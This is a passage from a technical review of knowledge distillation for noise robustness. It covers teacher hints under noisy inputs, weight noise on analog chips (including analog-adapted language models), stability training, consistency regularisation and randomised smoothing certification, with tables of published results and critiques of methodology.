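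Early stopping may not suit every kind of hint. Hong and colleagues note that Phuong and Lampert found it unnecessary and possibly harmful when they studied output hints in linear networks, with teacher and student given the same inputs.

### How much data the student and teacher need

On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues varied the number of images used to train the teacher and the student, both ResNet-18 networks. The hint compared the two networks' activations at the end of each stage and had a weight of 0.001. They trained for 300 epochs with no dropout and no data augmentation other than the noise. They set aside 2,000 test images for validation, kept the best epoch and averaged the results over five random seeds. They counted the hint as useful if it lowered the test error by at least 2% relative to a student trained on the same noisy images with labels alone.

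At $\sigma=0.5$ (the paper doesn't state the pixel scale), no teacher helped when the student had very few images. With a moderate number the hint was useful, but the more images the student had, the more clean images the teacher needed. With a large number the hint helped little. This last result agrees with the earlier linear example, in which a slightly wrong teacher loses its advantage as the student's data grow.

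The lower limit is more surprising, because Srinivas and Fleuret more than doubled a student's accuracy with an output hint and one clean image per class. Hong and colleagues suggest that a student with too few noisy images can't extract any meaningful pattern, however good the teacher's features are. The fixed hint weight may also contribute, since a student with few labels might need a stronger hint.

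In a second experiment, the student had 320 images per class and the hint had to lower its error by 4%. The table shows the smallest teacher training set that achieved this, in steps of 100.

| Noise level σ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images per class for the teacher | 200 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 800 |

A 4% relative gain is small. If the student without a hint is wrong on half the test images, the gain is 2 points of accuracy. Individual entries may therefore depend on chance, but the steady rise from 200 to 800 is probably real. Stronger noise hides more of the image, so the student depends more on the quality of the teacher's features.

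The student trained with a hint has access to more information than the one trained without it. At $\sigma=0.5$, the teacher was trained on 800 labelled images per class, whereas the student without a hint has only 320. Because the noise is simulated, training directly on noisy versions of all 800 images is also possible and might work better than the hint. The result is more relevant where noisy images are scarce and hard to simulate but clean ones are plentiful. At $\sigma=0.1$, the teacher needs fewer images than the student has, so extra labelled data probably can't explain the whole gain. But the hint student still benefits indirectly from clean versions of its images, which the other student isn't given. A student trained on both clean and noisy images with labels would be a fairer comparison.

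### Teachers that split the task into simple parts

According to the third theorem of Hong and colleagues, other things matter besides a teacher's accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is a weighted sum of $s$ relevant inputs out of $d$, with weights $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_s$. The teacher is always right on clean inputs, and each of its $s$ hidden units computes one term, $\beta_ix_i$. The hint adds up these units in groups of $g$, and the student has to match each group's sum. The student therefore receives every term separately when $g=1$, and only the total, which is the teacher's output, when $g=s$.

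The student also has a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights, which favours using few inputs. Under some technical conditions, the number of examples it needs grows as $g^2\log d$, however many inputs are relevant. Its expected squared error is then within a constant factor of the best possible value, which for inputs of variance 1 is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\sum_i\beta_i^2$$

A student with the same penalty but only labels needs a number of examples at least proportional to $s$, because it has to find all the relevant inputs from a single total, whereas a hidden unit with its own target has to find only one. In a simulation with up to 4,000 inputs, of which 5% were relevant, the students had 30 to 40 examples. As the number of inputs grew, the error of the student with separate targets ($g=1$) stayed close to the best possible, while the error of the label-trained student got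 much worse.

The theorem's assumptions leave out most of what makes real networks difficult. Both networks are linear, the teacher is perfect, and the student copies the teacher's second layer. The loss contains no labels, so the theorem doesn't describe the usual combination of labels and a hint. Most importantly, each hidden unit depends on a single input, while units in an image classifier combine many pixels. The theorem also doesn't give a way to measure how well a real teacher has divided its task.

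Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with 20,000 hidden units at $\sigma=0.3$. Larger groups led to higher test error unless the student had very few examples, even though the teacher computed the same function at every group size. They attribute this to smaller groups having simpler features. But smaller groups also provide more targets (20,000 values per example for groups of one, 20 for groups of 1,000), and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

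### Hidden-layer hints compared with output hints

For real networks, direct comparisons of hidden-layer and output hints under noise are scarce and mostly involve speech. Tripathi and colleagues found that the output hint made Hindi speech recognition worse, while matching hidden layers and attention barely changed it. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues trained students with Gaussian noise. Those trained with FitNets did slightly better than those trained with plain distillation when tested under Gaussian noise, and clearly better under Poisson noise. FitNets also includes an output hint, so this comparison shows what the hidden-layer stage adds, not which hint is better alone.

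Two papers have designs suited to a test on noisy images. *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026) keeps the teacher, training settings and output hint fixed, then adds a hidden-layer hint for students of several widths. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compares output and hidden-layer hints on CIFAR-10 with four pairs of networks. It tunes the temperature and hint weight on separate validation images before running five seeds. Using the same noise for every student and adding a student trained with noise but no hints would show whether either hint is worth adding.

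How the loss measures distance may matter as much as the choice of layer. *What Actually Makes Correlation-Based SSL Distillation Noise-Robust?* tests hidden-layer hints on speech, adding noise only to the student's input. A simple classifier then uses the student's activations to predict which of four types of noise is present. Lower accuracy means the activations carry less information about the noise. The classifier's accuracy is 96.88% for a student trained without noise, 80.05% after noisy training with an ordinary distance between activations, and 56.30% when a correlation-based loss replaces that distance.

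The correlation loss rewards each student activation for rising and falling with the corresponding teacher activation across a batch. If the student's activation is the teacher's signal plus independent noise, their correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance}+\text{noise variance}}}$$

Shrinking the activation reduces signal and noise together and leaves the correlation unchanged, so the student has to improve the signal-to-noise ratio to raise the correlation. With squared distance, however, shrinking can lower the loss, as in the linear example where the weight fell from 1 to 0.8.

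### Choosing the teacher

The stronger the noise or the larger the student's training set, the more clean data the teacher should have learned from. Its features should also be recoverable from noisy inputs. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At $\sigma=0.5$, even the best linear student leaves 71% of the variance of their difference unrecovered, compared with 12% for their sum. A teacher that relies on fine differences therefore gives the student targets it mostly can't match.

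Work on adversarial perturbations provides some evidence for this. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the teacher processes only clean images, but training it to resist attacks is still key to the method's success. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value, taking the teacher's features from the attacked image instead of the clean one gives worse results. A teacher trained on some random noise might likewise give better hints from clean images to students that receive noisy ones, but the adversarial result doesn't establish that.

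If no clean images exist, a denoiser can produce the teacher's inputs. *Ditch the Denoiser* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on denoised photographs and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. Training then continued on the noisy originals, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's scores for the whole image and for each patch. Under extreme noise, with a standard deviation equal to the full brightness range, accuracy on ImageNet was 4.8% higher than with training on noisy images throughout. The hint worked only if the teacher and student had the same weights at the start of noisy training, because the outputs of a separately trained network didn't match the student's.

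The 4.8% gain comes from the denoised start and the hint together, and the start alone can make a large difference. In a small experiment on handwritten digits without a frozen teacher, Lu and colleagues reached 64.55% accuracy on noisy digits after 50 epochs of noisy training, compared with 83.05% after 30 clean epochs followed by 20 noisy ones. For anyone who has a trained teacher of the right architecture, a sensible first step is therefore to start the student from the teacher's weights and train it on noise without a hint.

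### Choosing the layers

The last hidden layer is the safest place to start, because hints there don't conflict with hints on the output. For a flexible student and squared error, the best match to a hidden-layer hint on a noisy image is the average of the teacher's activations over the clean images that could have produced it. The teacher's final layer is linear, so it turns this average into the average of the teacher's scores, which is also the best match to an output hint.

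Matching a hint at an earlier layer can make the student lose information it needs to classify the image. Suppose a hidden feature is −1, 0 or 1, and the class depends only on whether it is zero. One noisy image clearly comes from a clean image with the value 0, and another is equally likely to come from one with the value −1 or 1. The best match to the hint is 0 for both, although they belong to different classes. A student that follows the hint perfectly loses the distinction if it has no other feature that preserves it. An earlier hint also gives the student fewer layers in which to remove the noise.

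However, Romero and colleagues warned that a hint close to the output leaves the student less freedom. Neither Gnanasambandam and Chan nor Hong and colleagues compare individual layers, so it makes sense to add hints from earlier layers only if they improve accuracy on noisy validation images.

When the hints cover several layers, the loss should divide each layer's term by its number of activations, as in the low-light experiments. Hong and colleagues don't divide by layer size, so larger layers count more in their loss. In the usual CIFAR version of ResNet-18, the first stage outputs 65,536 activations and the last outputs 8,192, so the first counts eight times as much if the typical differences are equal. If the loss did divide by layer size, their hint weight of 0.001 would have to rise to about 66 for the first stage and 8 for the last to have the same effect.

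### When to stop

The best time to stop training is when accuracy on noisy validation images peaks, even if the training loss is still falling. The total loss is a poor guide because it includes the mismatch with the teacher, which can keep shrinking after the student's predictions have stopped improving. The validation images should come from outside the training and final test sets, with the same noise added at every check so that changes in accuracy come from the student and not the noise. A student trained with noise but no hint needs the same stopping rule, or the hint may appear to prevent overfitting that early stopping alone would have prevented.

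## Noise in the student's weights and noise in the teacher's signal

A hint from a noise-free copy of the network clearly improves accuracy when the student's input is clean but its weights are noisy, as they are on analog chips. Adding noise to the hint can make the student slightly more accurate on ordinary images but does little for its stability under noise.

### Weights on analog chips

An analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell. Inputs arrive as voltages, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up along a shared wire. The chip can therefore multiply a whole matrix by a vector without moving the weights, which saves time and energy. But it can't set the conductances exactly, and they drift over time. *Noisy Machines* (Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues, 2020) cites a small network whose accuracy was 91.7% on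 digital hardware and 76.7% on an analog chip that computes with light.

The small-noise expansion works for weights as it does for inputs. Let $\epsilon_k$ be independent noise on weight $w_k$, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. For squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S_{w+\epsilon}(x)-T(x)\|^2\approx\|S_w(x)-T(x)\|^2+\sum_k\sigma_k^2\left\|\frac{\partial S_w(x)}{\partial w_k}\right\|^2$$

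plus a curvature term that is zero wherever student and teacher agree. The penalty now applies to the student's sensitivity to its weights, and again the teacher does not appear in it. One thing does change in the teacher's favour. The student still receives the clean image, so its target for a given input no longer varies, as it does when the input is noisy.

### Training with a clean copy as the teacher

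Zhou and colleagues train the network as follows:

1. Train it normally, clip each layer's weights to within two standard deviations of zero, and fine-tune it back to full accuracy.
2. Freeze one copy as the teacher and use another as the student.
3. In each forward pass, add fresh Gaussian noise to the student's weights. Its standard deviation is $\eta$ times the width of the layer's weight range.
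4. Add the label loss and an output hint at temperature 6, with a hint weight of 1 and the usual factor $\tau^2$.
5. Compute the gradient at the noise-free weights and update those, keeping them within the fixed range.

Without the fixed range, training could increase the student's weights until the noise was relatively small. A real chip wouldn't allow this because its conductances are limited. Since the range is four standard deviations wide, $\eta=0.06$ means noise about a quarter as large as the standard deviation of the weights.

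The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Before retraining, the network's accuracy without noise is 74.94%.

| Training | η = 0.02 | η = 0.04 | η = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 72.98% | 64.38% | 46.28% |
| Weight noise, labels only | 73.51% | 70.14% | 65.29% |
| Weight noise and clean copy's hint | 74.01% | 71.44% | 67.53% |

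At $\eta=0.06$, noise training recovers 19.0 of the 28.7 accuracy points lost to noise, and the hint recovers another 2.2. These are averages over two training runs and 50 noise draws per run, with a spread of less than 0.2 points, so the hint's gain is not due to chance. As the noise increases, the gain grows from 0.5 to 2.2 points but falls from about a third to a quarter of the accuracy that noise training fails to recover.

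The paper's claim of almost twice the noise tolerance comes from a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. With the hint, the network tolerates an $\eta$ about 40% higher than with noise training alone. This is about twice the noise power, because power is the square of the standard deviation and $1.4^2\approx2$. The improvement is smaller on ImageNet. There, the hint allows roughly a fifth more noise at the same accuracy, or about 1.4 times the power, based on interpolation between the noise levels in the table.

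Zhou and colleagues don't report results for a student trained with distillation but without weight noise. Such a run would show how much of the gain comes from distillation in general, though it would probably change little here. Student and teacher start as identical copies, so without noise the hint's gradient is zero and only the labels can move the student. A run that combines noise with label smoothing would be more informative, whether the noise is in the weights or the inputs. The hint loss is also added to the full label loss without changing the learning rate, so the student with a hint may take larger steps.

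The best evidence that the hint helps with noise in particular comes from an 18-layer network with weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. At $\eta=0.057$, weight noise lowers the accuracy of the student without a hint by about 2.1 points and that of the student with one by about 0.6. Without noise at test time, the student with the hint is slightly worse. A hint that merely produced a better classifier would have improved both. (The ImageNet results can't confirm this, because the paper lists 74.942% without noise for all three methods, evidently the accuracy before retraining.)

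### Output hints and attention hints

*ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several hints under weight noise, again with a frozen clean copy as the teacher. Its main network is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, using attention weights to determine how much each patch contributes. The attention hint penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's attention weights, averaged over the patches that receive information.

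The simulated chip stores each 8-bit weight as eight binary digits and multiplies each digit by a random factor with standard deviation $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ isn't comparable with $\eta$. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, with the same noise level in training and testing.

| Training | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 86.28% | 64.34% | 2.09% |
| Noise and labels | 84.98% | 79.23% | 58.86% |
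| Noise, labels and output hint | 87.20% | 82.69% | 62.45% |
| Noise and output hint, no labels | 87.21% | 82.59% | 63.29% |
| Noise, labels and activation hint | 86.49% | 81.67% | 58.35% |
| Noise, labels and attention hint | 87.15% | 83.37% | 66.05% |
| Noise, labels, output and attention hints | 87.62% | 83.95% | 70.14% |

At $\sigma=0.20$, the output hint adds 3.6 points of accuracy and the attention hint adds 7.2, while matching ordinary hidden activations adds nothing. The student doesn't need labels if it has the output hint, but with either hidden-layer hint alone its accuracy stays below 15%, probably because nothing then trains the final layers to classify correctly despite the noise.

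These gains are less specific to noise than those of the 4-bit network. Yao and colleagues tested the networks trained at $\sigma=0.20$ with the noise turned off, and accuracy was 69.59% with labels only, 72.54% with the output hint and 79.29% with both hints. The two hints therefore add 9.7 points without noise and 11.3 with it. Most of their benefit seems to come from preserving what the original network had learned, which training with heavy noise otherwise destroys. Even at $\sigma=0.05$, noise training with labels alone gives a worse result than no retraining. A lower learning rate might limit this damage without a teacher, so it would be a useful comparison.

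Yao and colleagues attribute the results to attention drift, the divergence between clean and noisy attention. Across noise settings, average drift correlates with lost accuracy at 0.96. This is weaker evidence than it looks because more noise increases both, so almost any measure of internal disturbance would also correlate with lost accuracy. The gain from the attention hint is better evidence that attention matters. The reported spreads come from 30 noise draws at test time, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

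The last layers matter most. Drift is small in the first eight of the network's 12 blocks and grows quickly in the last four. Matching attention in only those four gives an average accuracy of 79.68%, compared with 80.09% for all 12, and reduces the extra training time over noise training from 83% to 41%. Varying the temperature of the output hint between 0.5 and 8 changes the average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

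### Language models on analog chips

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues at IBM and ETH Zürich, 2025) adapted two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, to analog hardware. The original training data were not available, so each model first generated 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by sampling from its own predictions. This was less than 1% of the text used in the original training. Each model then served as the teacher for a student that learned from this text under simulated hardware conditions.

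Each forward pass adds Gaussian noise to the student's weights, with a standard deviation of 2% to 3% of the largest weight in the same channel. It also rounds the inputs and outputs of the student's layers to 8 bits. Training clips the weights after every update. On 96 older GPUs, training took about 230 hours for Phi-3-mini and 90 hours for the smaller Llama model.

The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, with and without noise modelled on a real 64-core chip. LLM-QAT is a rival method that trains a model to work with weights rounded to 4 bits.

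| Model | Original, no noise | Original, noise | Analog version, no noise | Analog version, noise | LLM-QAT, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 70.03% | 62.02% | 68.44% | 66.22% | 60.58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.49% | 35.68% | 43.22% | 40.91% | 37.92% |

Noise lowers the original Phi-3-mini's score by 8.0 points and the analog version's by 2.2, although the analog version starts 1.6 points lower. The analog version's scores also vary less. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original scores 58.5% under noise with a standard deviation of 8.1 points over ten draws, and the analog version scores 71.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0. The simulated noise is mainly the error left after writing weights to a chip, so each draw resembles a separately programmed chip, and the original model's accuracy could vary considerably from one chip to another.

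The comparison with LLM-QAT doesn't show what distillation contributes, because LLM-QAT also distils from the original model on generated text. The two methods differ in weight noise, clipping and the precision of the weights. According to Büchel and colleagues, clipping improves robustness more than noise injection does, and combining them works best. The chip scales weights so that the largest one uses the highest conductance, so a few very large weights push the others towards low conductances, where noise is relatively stronger. Clipping removes those outliers whether or not the network learns from a teacher.

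Büchel and colleagues report that FineWeb, an open collection of web text, also gives good results "as long as distillation is used". Distillation should matter more on web text than on generated text. In generated text, every next token is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher is perfect by construction. The hint then only makes the targets less variable, which should matter little with 20 billion tokens. In web text, the next words come from other writers, and training on them would pull the model away from its original behaviour, which distillation prevents.

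Yao and colleagues also tested their hints on language models, with much less training. At $\sigma=0.20$, the two hints together lowered the perplexity of Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion weights) from 2,330 to 941. A perplexity of 941 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 941 equally likely tokens, so it is still practically useless at this noise level. Training consisted of five passes over only 262,144 tokens.

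Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, avoid retraining the whole model by leaving the weights on the chip fixed and training small additional matrices. *Efficient Transformer Adaptation for Analog In-Memory Computing Using Low-Rank Adapters* takes the same approach. Another option is to use a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several rounds. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, found that diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise on a cluster of 16 analog chips as models that write one token at a time. Models that write one token at a time can't revise earlier tokens, so an early error affects everything after it.

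### Noisy teacher scores

Sau and Balasubramanian (2016), in *Deep Model Compression*, add noise to the teacher's scores, which serve as the hint. Their student sees clean images and learns to match these scores by squared error. For a random 15% of the images in each batch on MNIST and SVHN, they multiply each score $z_i$ by $1+\xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise is meant to imitate learning the same subject from several teachers.

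They argue that this amounts to adding a regulariser, as Bishop showed for noisy inputs. However, their derivation replaces a product that can be positive or negative with a product of lengths, which is never negative. With the correct product, the expected loss for a perturbed image is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i\big(S_i(x)-(1+\xi_i)z_i\big)^2=\sum_i\big(S_i(x)-z_i\big)^2+\sigma^2\sum_i z_i^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the student, so the noise doesn't change the best student or the average gradient. It only makes individual updates more random, much as a smaller batch would. This randomness may still lead training to a solution that generalises better, but it doesn't penalise the student's sensitivity to its inputs or weights.

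The reported gains are modest. On MNIST, the teacher makes 68 errors on 10,000 test images, the student trained on noise-free scores makes 97, and students trained on noisy scores make between 86 and 96, depending on $\sigma$. All ten noise levels do better than no noise, which suggests a real effect, but the largest improvement is 11 errors, and that is the best of ten settings. On SVHN, the error rate falls from 4.6% to 4.45% at the best noise level, and stronger noise makes it worse. Both results are on ordinary test images, so they measure generalisation and not stability.

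TeKAP (ICLR 2025) also perturbs a single teacher's signal to imitate several teachers. When such perturbations average zero and the loss is squared error, the same calculation applies, so any gain in stability under noise would have to come indirectly from the training dynamics.

### A teacher with active dropout

In Arani and colleagues' Fickle Teacher method, the noise in the teacher's signal comes from dropout instead of Gaussian noise. The teacher trains with dropout and keeps it on while teaching, so its output for the same image varies slightly each time. The student trains on clean images without dropout. The table compares the Fickle Teacher student that had the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose teacher used a dropout rate of 0.4, to other students of the same architecture. The corruption score again counts only images that the student classified correctly when clean, and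 the spreads are standard deviations over five seeds.

| Student | Clean accuracy | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 93.95 ± 0.18% | 74.38 ± 0.67% |
| Plain distillation | 94.28 ± 0.09% | 74.57 ± 0.29% |
| Matching angles between outputs | 94.62 ± 0.14% | 75.33 ± 0.22% |
| Fickle Teacher | 94.67 ± 0.09% | 75.09 ± 0.51% |

Compared with plain distillation, Fickle Teacher raises clean accuracy by 0.39 points, about seven times the standard error of the difference. The corruption score rises by 0.52 points, only about twice its standard error, and this is the largest gain among the five dropout rates tried. At rates of 0.2 and 0.5, the score rises by 0.1 points or less. Arani and colleagues describe Fickle Teacher as improving robustness to common corruptions, but the improvement is much smaller than that from Soft Randomization, which adds noise to the student's input and raised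 the score by more than 9 points at $\sigma=0.05$. The student that matches angles between the teacher's outputs for different images does as well as Fickle Teacher on both measures without noise in the teacher.

The gain in clean accuracy is more convincing, and it also appears on SVHN, where the best student reaches 97.09%, against 96.80% with plain distillation. Its cause is less clear, because at a dropout rate of 0.4, training lasted 350 epochs instead of the usual 200, and the teacher had itself been trained with dropout. Plain distillation for 350 epochs from the same teacher, with the teacher's dropout switched off during distillation, would show whether the variation in the teacher's answers matters.

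There is some reason to doubt that dropout noise in the teacher's signal matters much. As in Soft Randomization, the best student matches the teacher's average scores, in this case averaged over all dropout patterns. Switching dropout off in the usual way approximates that average in a single pass, so the teacher gives nearly the same target on average with dropout on or off. For the student to become stable under noise, it has to be trained with noise in its own inputs or weights.

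## Using the network's own clean output as the hint, and certified stability

A network can act as its own teacher if the loss penalises differences between its outputs on the noisy and clean versions of an image. This needs no second network, but on CIFAR-10 it did no better than noise augmentation when the test noise matched the training noise. Matching the network's outputs on different noisy copies of an image worked much better. Using a separate teacher that already tolerated noise improved results further on CIFAR-10 with little extra computation, but on ImageNet it limited the student's accuracy.

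### Stability training

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted networks to give nearly the same output for nearly identical images, such as a photograph and its compressed copy. For a classifier with probabilities $s$, their loss is

$$L=H\big(y,\,s(x)\big)+\lambda\,H\big(s(x),\,s(x+\delta)\big)$$

The label loss applies only to the clean image, whereas noise augmentation applies it to the noisy one. The same weights produce both outputs in the hint, so every update also changes the target.

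With squared error, the small-noise expansion becomes very simple. Putting the student in the teacher's place removes the clean mismatch and the curvature term, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S(x+\delta)-S(x)\|^2\approx\sigma^2\|J_S(x)\|^2$$

In the earlier linear example, where the labels are $y=x$ and the student is $wx$, the total loss is $(w-1)^2+\lambda\sigma^2w^2$, which is smallest at $w=1/(1+\lambda\sigma^2)$. At $\lambda=1$, this is the same as the loss of noise augmentation. The self-hint therefore only adds the ability to smooth more or less than noise augmentation does, and in this example $\lambda=1$ gives the lowest error on noisy inputs.

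Zheng and colleagues kept noise out of the label loss because they found that noise augmentation made the network underfit. In ranking images by similarity, their network scored 7,312 points without noise, 6,300 with noise augmentation at $\sigma=0.1$ and 5,065 at $\sigma=0.2$. With stability training it scored 7,368. The comparison was uneven, though, because for stability training they first trained the network normally and then fine-tuned only its last layers, with a hint weight of at most 1. Stability training's milder effect on the task may partly reflect a weaker penalty.

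On ImageNet, stability training raised accuracy on heavily compressed images from 61.1% to 67.9% and left accuracy on the originals almost unchanged (77.8% and 77.9%). The training noise was Gaussian, so the benefit carried over to a distortion that the network had not seen. However, the experiment included no comparison with a network trained with noise augmentation and no test on random noise.

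Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with data augmentation on ImageNet. Stability training did as well or better for specific distortions, and consistently better against types and strengths of distortion absent from training. It also depended less on the exact settings.

### The constant answer

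Like Abu-Mostafa's invariance hint, the hint in stability training can be satisfied by a network that gives the same output for every input. In the linear example, removing the label loss sends $w$ to zero. Treating the clean output as a fixed number during each update doesn't remove this solution, because a constant network's clean and noisy outputs are still equal.

The label loss penalises a constant answer, but a large hint weight can outweigh that penalty. Suppose the hint uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and there are ten equally common classes. A network that always gives each class a probability of 10% has a label loss of $\ln 10\approx2.30$ and no mismatch, so its total loss is 2.30 at any hint weight. At a hint weight of 20, a useful network has a lower total loss only if its average mismatch is below 0.115. Early in training, a constant output may be much easier to reach.

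This happens in practice. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) reports results for stability training on CIFAR-10 with five hint weights and three noise levels. At weights of 5, 10 and 20, accuracy was between 10% and 11% at every noise level, about what guessing achieves.

A frozen copy of the trained network is a safer source of targets than the network's own current output, because the network cannot match the copy by giving every image the same output, even when it trains without labels. Zhou and colleagues used such a copy to train a network to tolerate weight noise. However, the copy's mistakes remain in the targets throughout training, while a network that supplies its own targets can still correct them.

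### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn stability under random noise into a guarantee against chosen perturbations. Instead of classifying an image once, their method classifies many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. To certify one image, it works as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
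2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the candidate's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the candidate and its certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability $p$. No perturbation shorter than $R$ can change the majority answer. At $\sigma=0.5$, $p=0.9$ gives $0.5\times1.28=0.64$, and $p=0.99$ gives $0.5\times2.33=1.16$.

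The proof looks for the worst case. Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all classifiers that give the candidate a probability of $p$ before the move, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Even there, the candidate keeps a probability of

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half as long as $r<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The argument assumes nothing about the network. Cohen and colleagues also prove that $p$ alone can't justify a larger radius.

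### What the radius guarantees

The guarantee is that the majority answer stays the same, even if it is wrong, so a network that gives every image the same answer gets the largest possible radius on all of them. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. The guarantee applies to the vote over all possible noise, not to a single pass through the network. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because $p$ is estimated from a sample.

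The radius is also short compared with many everyday changes. Brightening every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 of 255 steps is a change of length 1.7, which is outside the radius of 1.16. Sensor noise at $\sigma=0.05$ is also outside it, with a typical length of 2.8, but would probably do little harm because adding it to smoothing noise at 0.5 only raises the total noise level to about 0.502. $p$ is therefore the more useful measure of stability under random noise, while the radius is useful when someone might choose the perturbation.

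Unlike noisy accuracy, certified accuracy depends on how errors are spread across images. Suppose one network is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, while another is right on all copies of 90% of the images and on none of the rest. Both have a noisy accuracy of 90%, but at $\sigma=0.5$ the first has a certified accuracy of zero at radius 1 and the second has 90%. Training can therefore raise certified accuracy by making the answers for each image more consistent, even if noisy accuracy stays the same.

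Cohen and colleagues trained their networks with noise augmentation and no hint. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. Certifying one image on a graphics processor took 110 seconds for ImageNet and 15 seconds for CIFAR-10. Predicting from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the method then abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. The number of samples also limits the certified radius, which can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$ even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label.

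### Matching noisy copies to each other

The vote uses only noisy copies, so the network's output on the clean image doesn't matter. Jeong and Shin therefore replaced the clean output as the target with the network's average output over several noisy copies, $\bar s(x)$. Their loss, averaged over the copies, is

$$L=H\big(y,\,s(x+\delta)\big)+\lambda\,H\big(\bar s(x),\,s(x+\delta)\big)$$

Two copies per image were enough. With squared error and small noise, this hint would again penalise the Jacobian, so the expansion doesn't explain why it should work better than stability training. But noise at $\sigma=0.5$ is far from small, and Cohen and colleagues point out that noisy images at such levels have almost no overlap with natural ones. According to Jeong and Shin, stability training forces the network to do well on both kinds of image, while their loss requires this only on noisy ones.

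The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 110-layer network at $\sigma=0.5$. The average radius counts wrong answers as zero. SmoothAdv is a rival method that trains on adversarial perturbations of the smoothed classifier.

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 |
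| Stability training | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% | 0.521 |
| Consistency, hint weight 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 0.725 |
| Consistency, hint weight 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 |
| SmoothAdv, best settings | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 |

In Jeong and Shin's comparison, stability training does no better than noise augmentation, even at its best hint weight. This is consistent with Laermann and colleagues, who found that stability training had its clearest advantage on distortions absent from training, but Jeong and Shin use the same smoothing noise in training and testing.

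Consistency regularisation adds 14 points at radius 1 and, at a hint weight of 10, loses less than one point at radius 0. These are single runs, but on MNIST the average radius varied by less than 0.01 between five seeds, so chance can't explain a gap of 0.2. Training took 8.7 hours, against 4.6 for noise augmentation and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. Consistency regularisation processes twice as many noisy images as noise augmentation, so a noise-augmented run with two copies per image would be a fairer comparison, though it seems unlikely to close the gap.

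The improvement is smaller on ImageNet. At $\sigma=0.5$, certified accuracy at radius 1 rises from 37% to 41%, and accuracy at radius 0 falls from 57% to 54%. The test used 500 images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 2 points. The gain at radius 1.5, from 29% to 37%, is more convincing.

The hint weight needs an upper limit here too. On MNIST at $\sigma=1$, raising it from 0 to 20 increased the average radius from 1.62 to 1.75 but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 96.4% to 92.5%. At a weight of 40, accuracy was 11.3% at every radius. This is the proportion of test images showing the digit 1, so the network had evidently learned to predict "1" for every image.

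Choosing the weight by average radius alone can also set it too high, because larger radii on easy images offset new errors on hard ones. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 10 to 20 increases the average radius by only 0.012 but lowers accuracy at radius 0 by 5.8 points.

### A denoiser in front of a frozen classifier

Sometimes nobody can retrain the classifier, for example because it runs behind a company's online service. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser to clean up each noisy copy before classification. Their stability objective is

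$$L=H\big(f(x),\,s(D(x+\delta))\big)$$

where $D$ is the denoiser, $s$ gives the classifier's probabilities and $f(x)$ puts all the probability on the class that the same classifier predicts for the clean image. This is a clean-to-noisy output hint from a frozen teacher, reduced to a single class. Only the denoiser's weights change.

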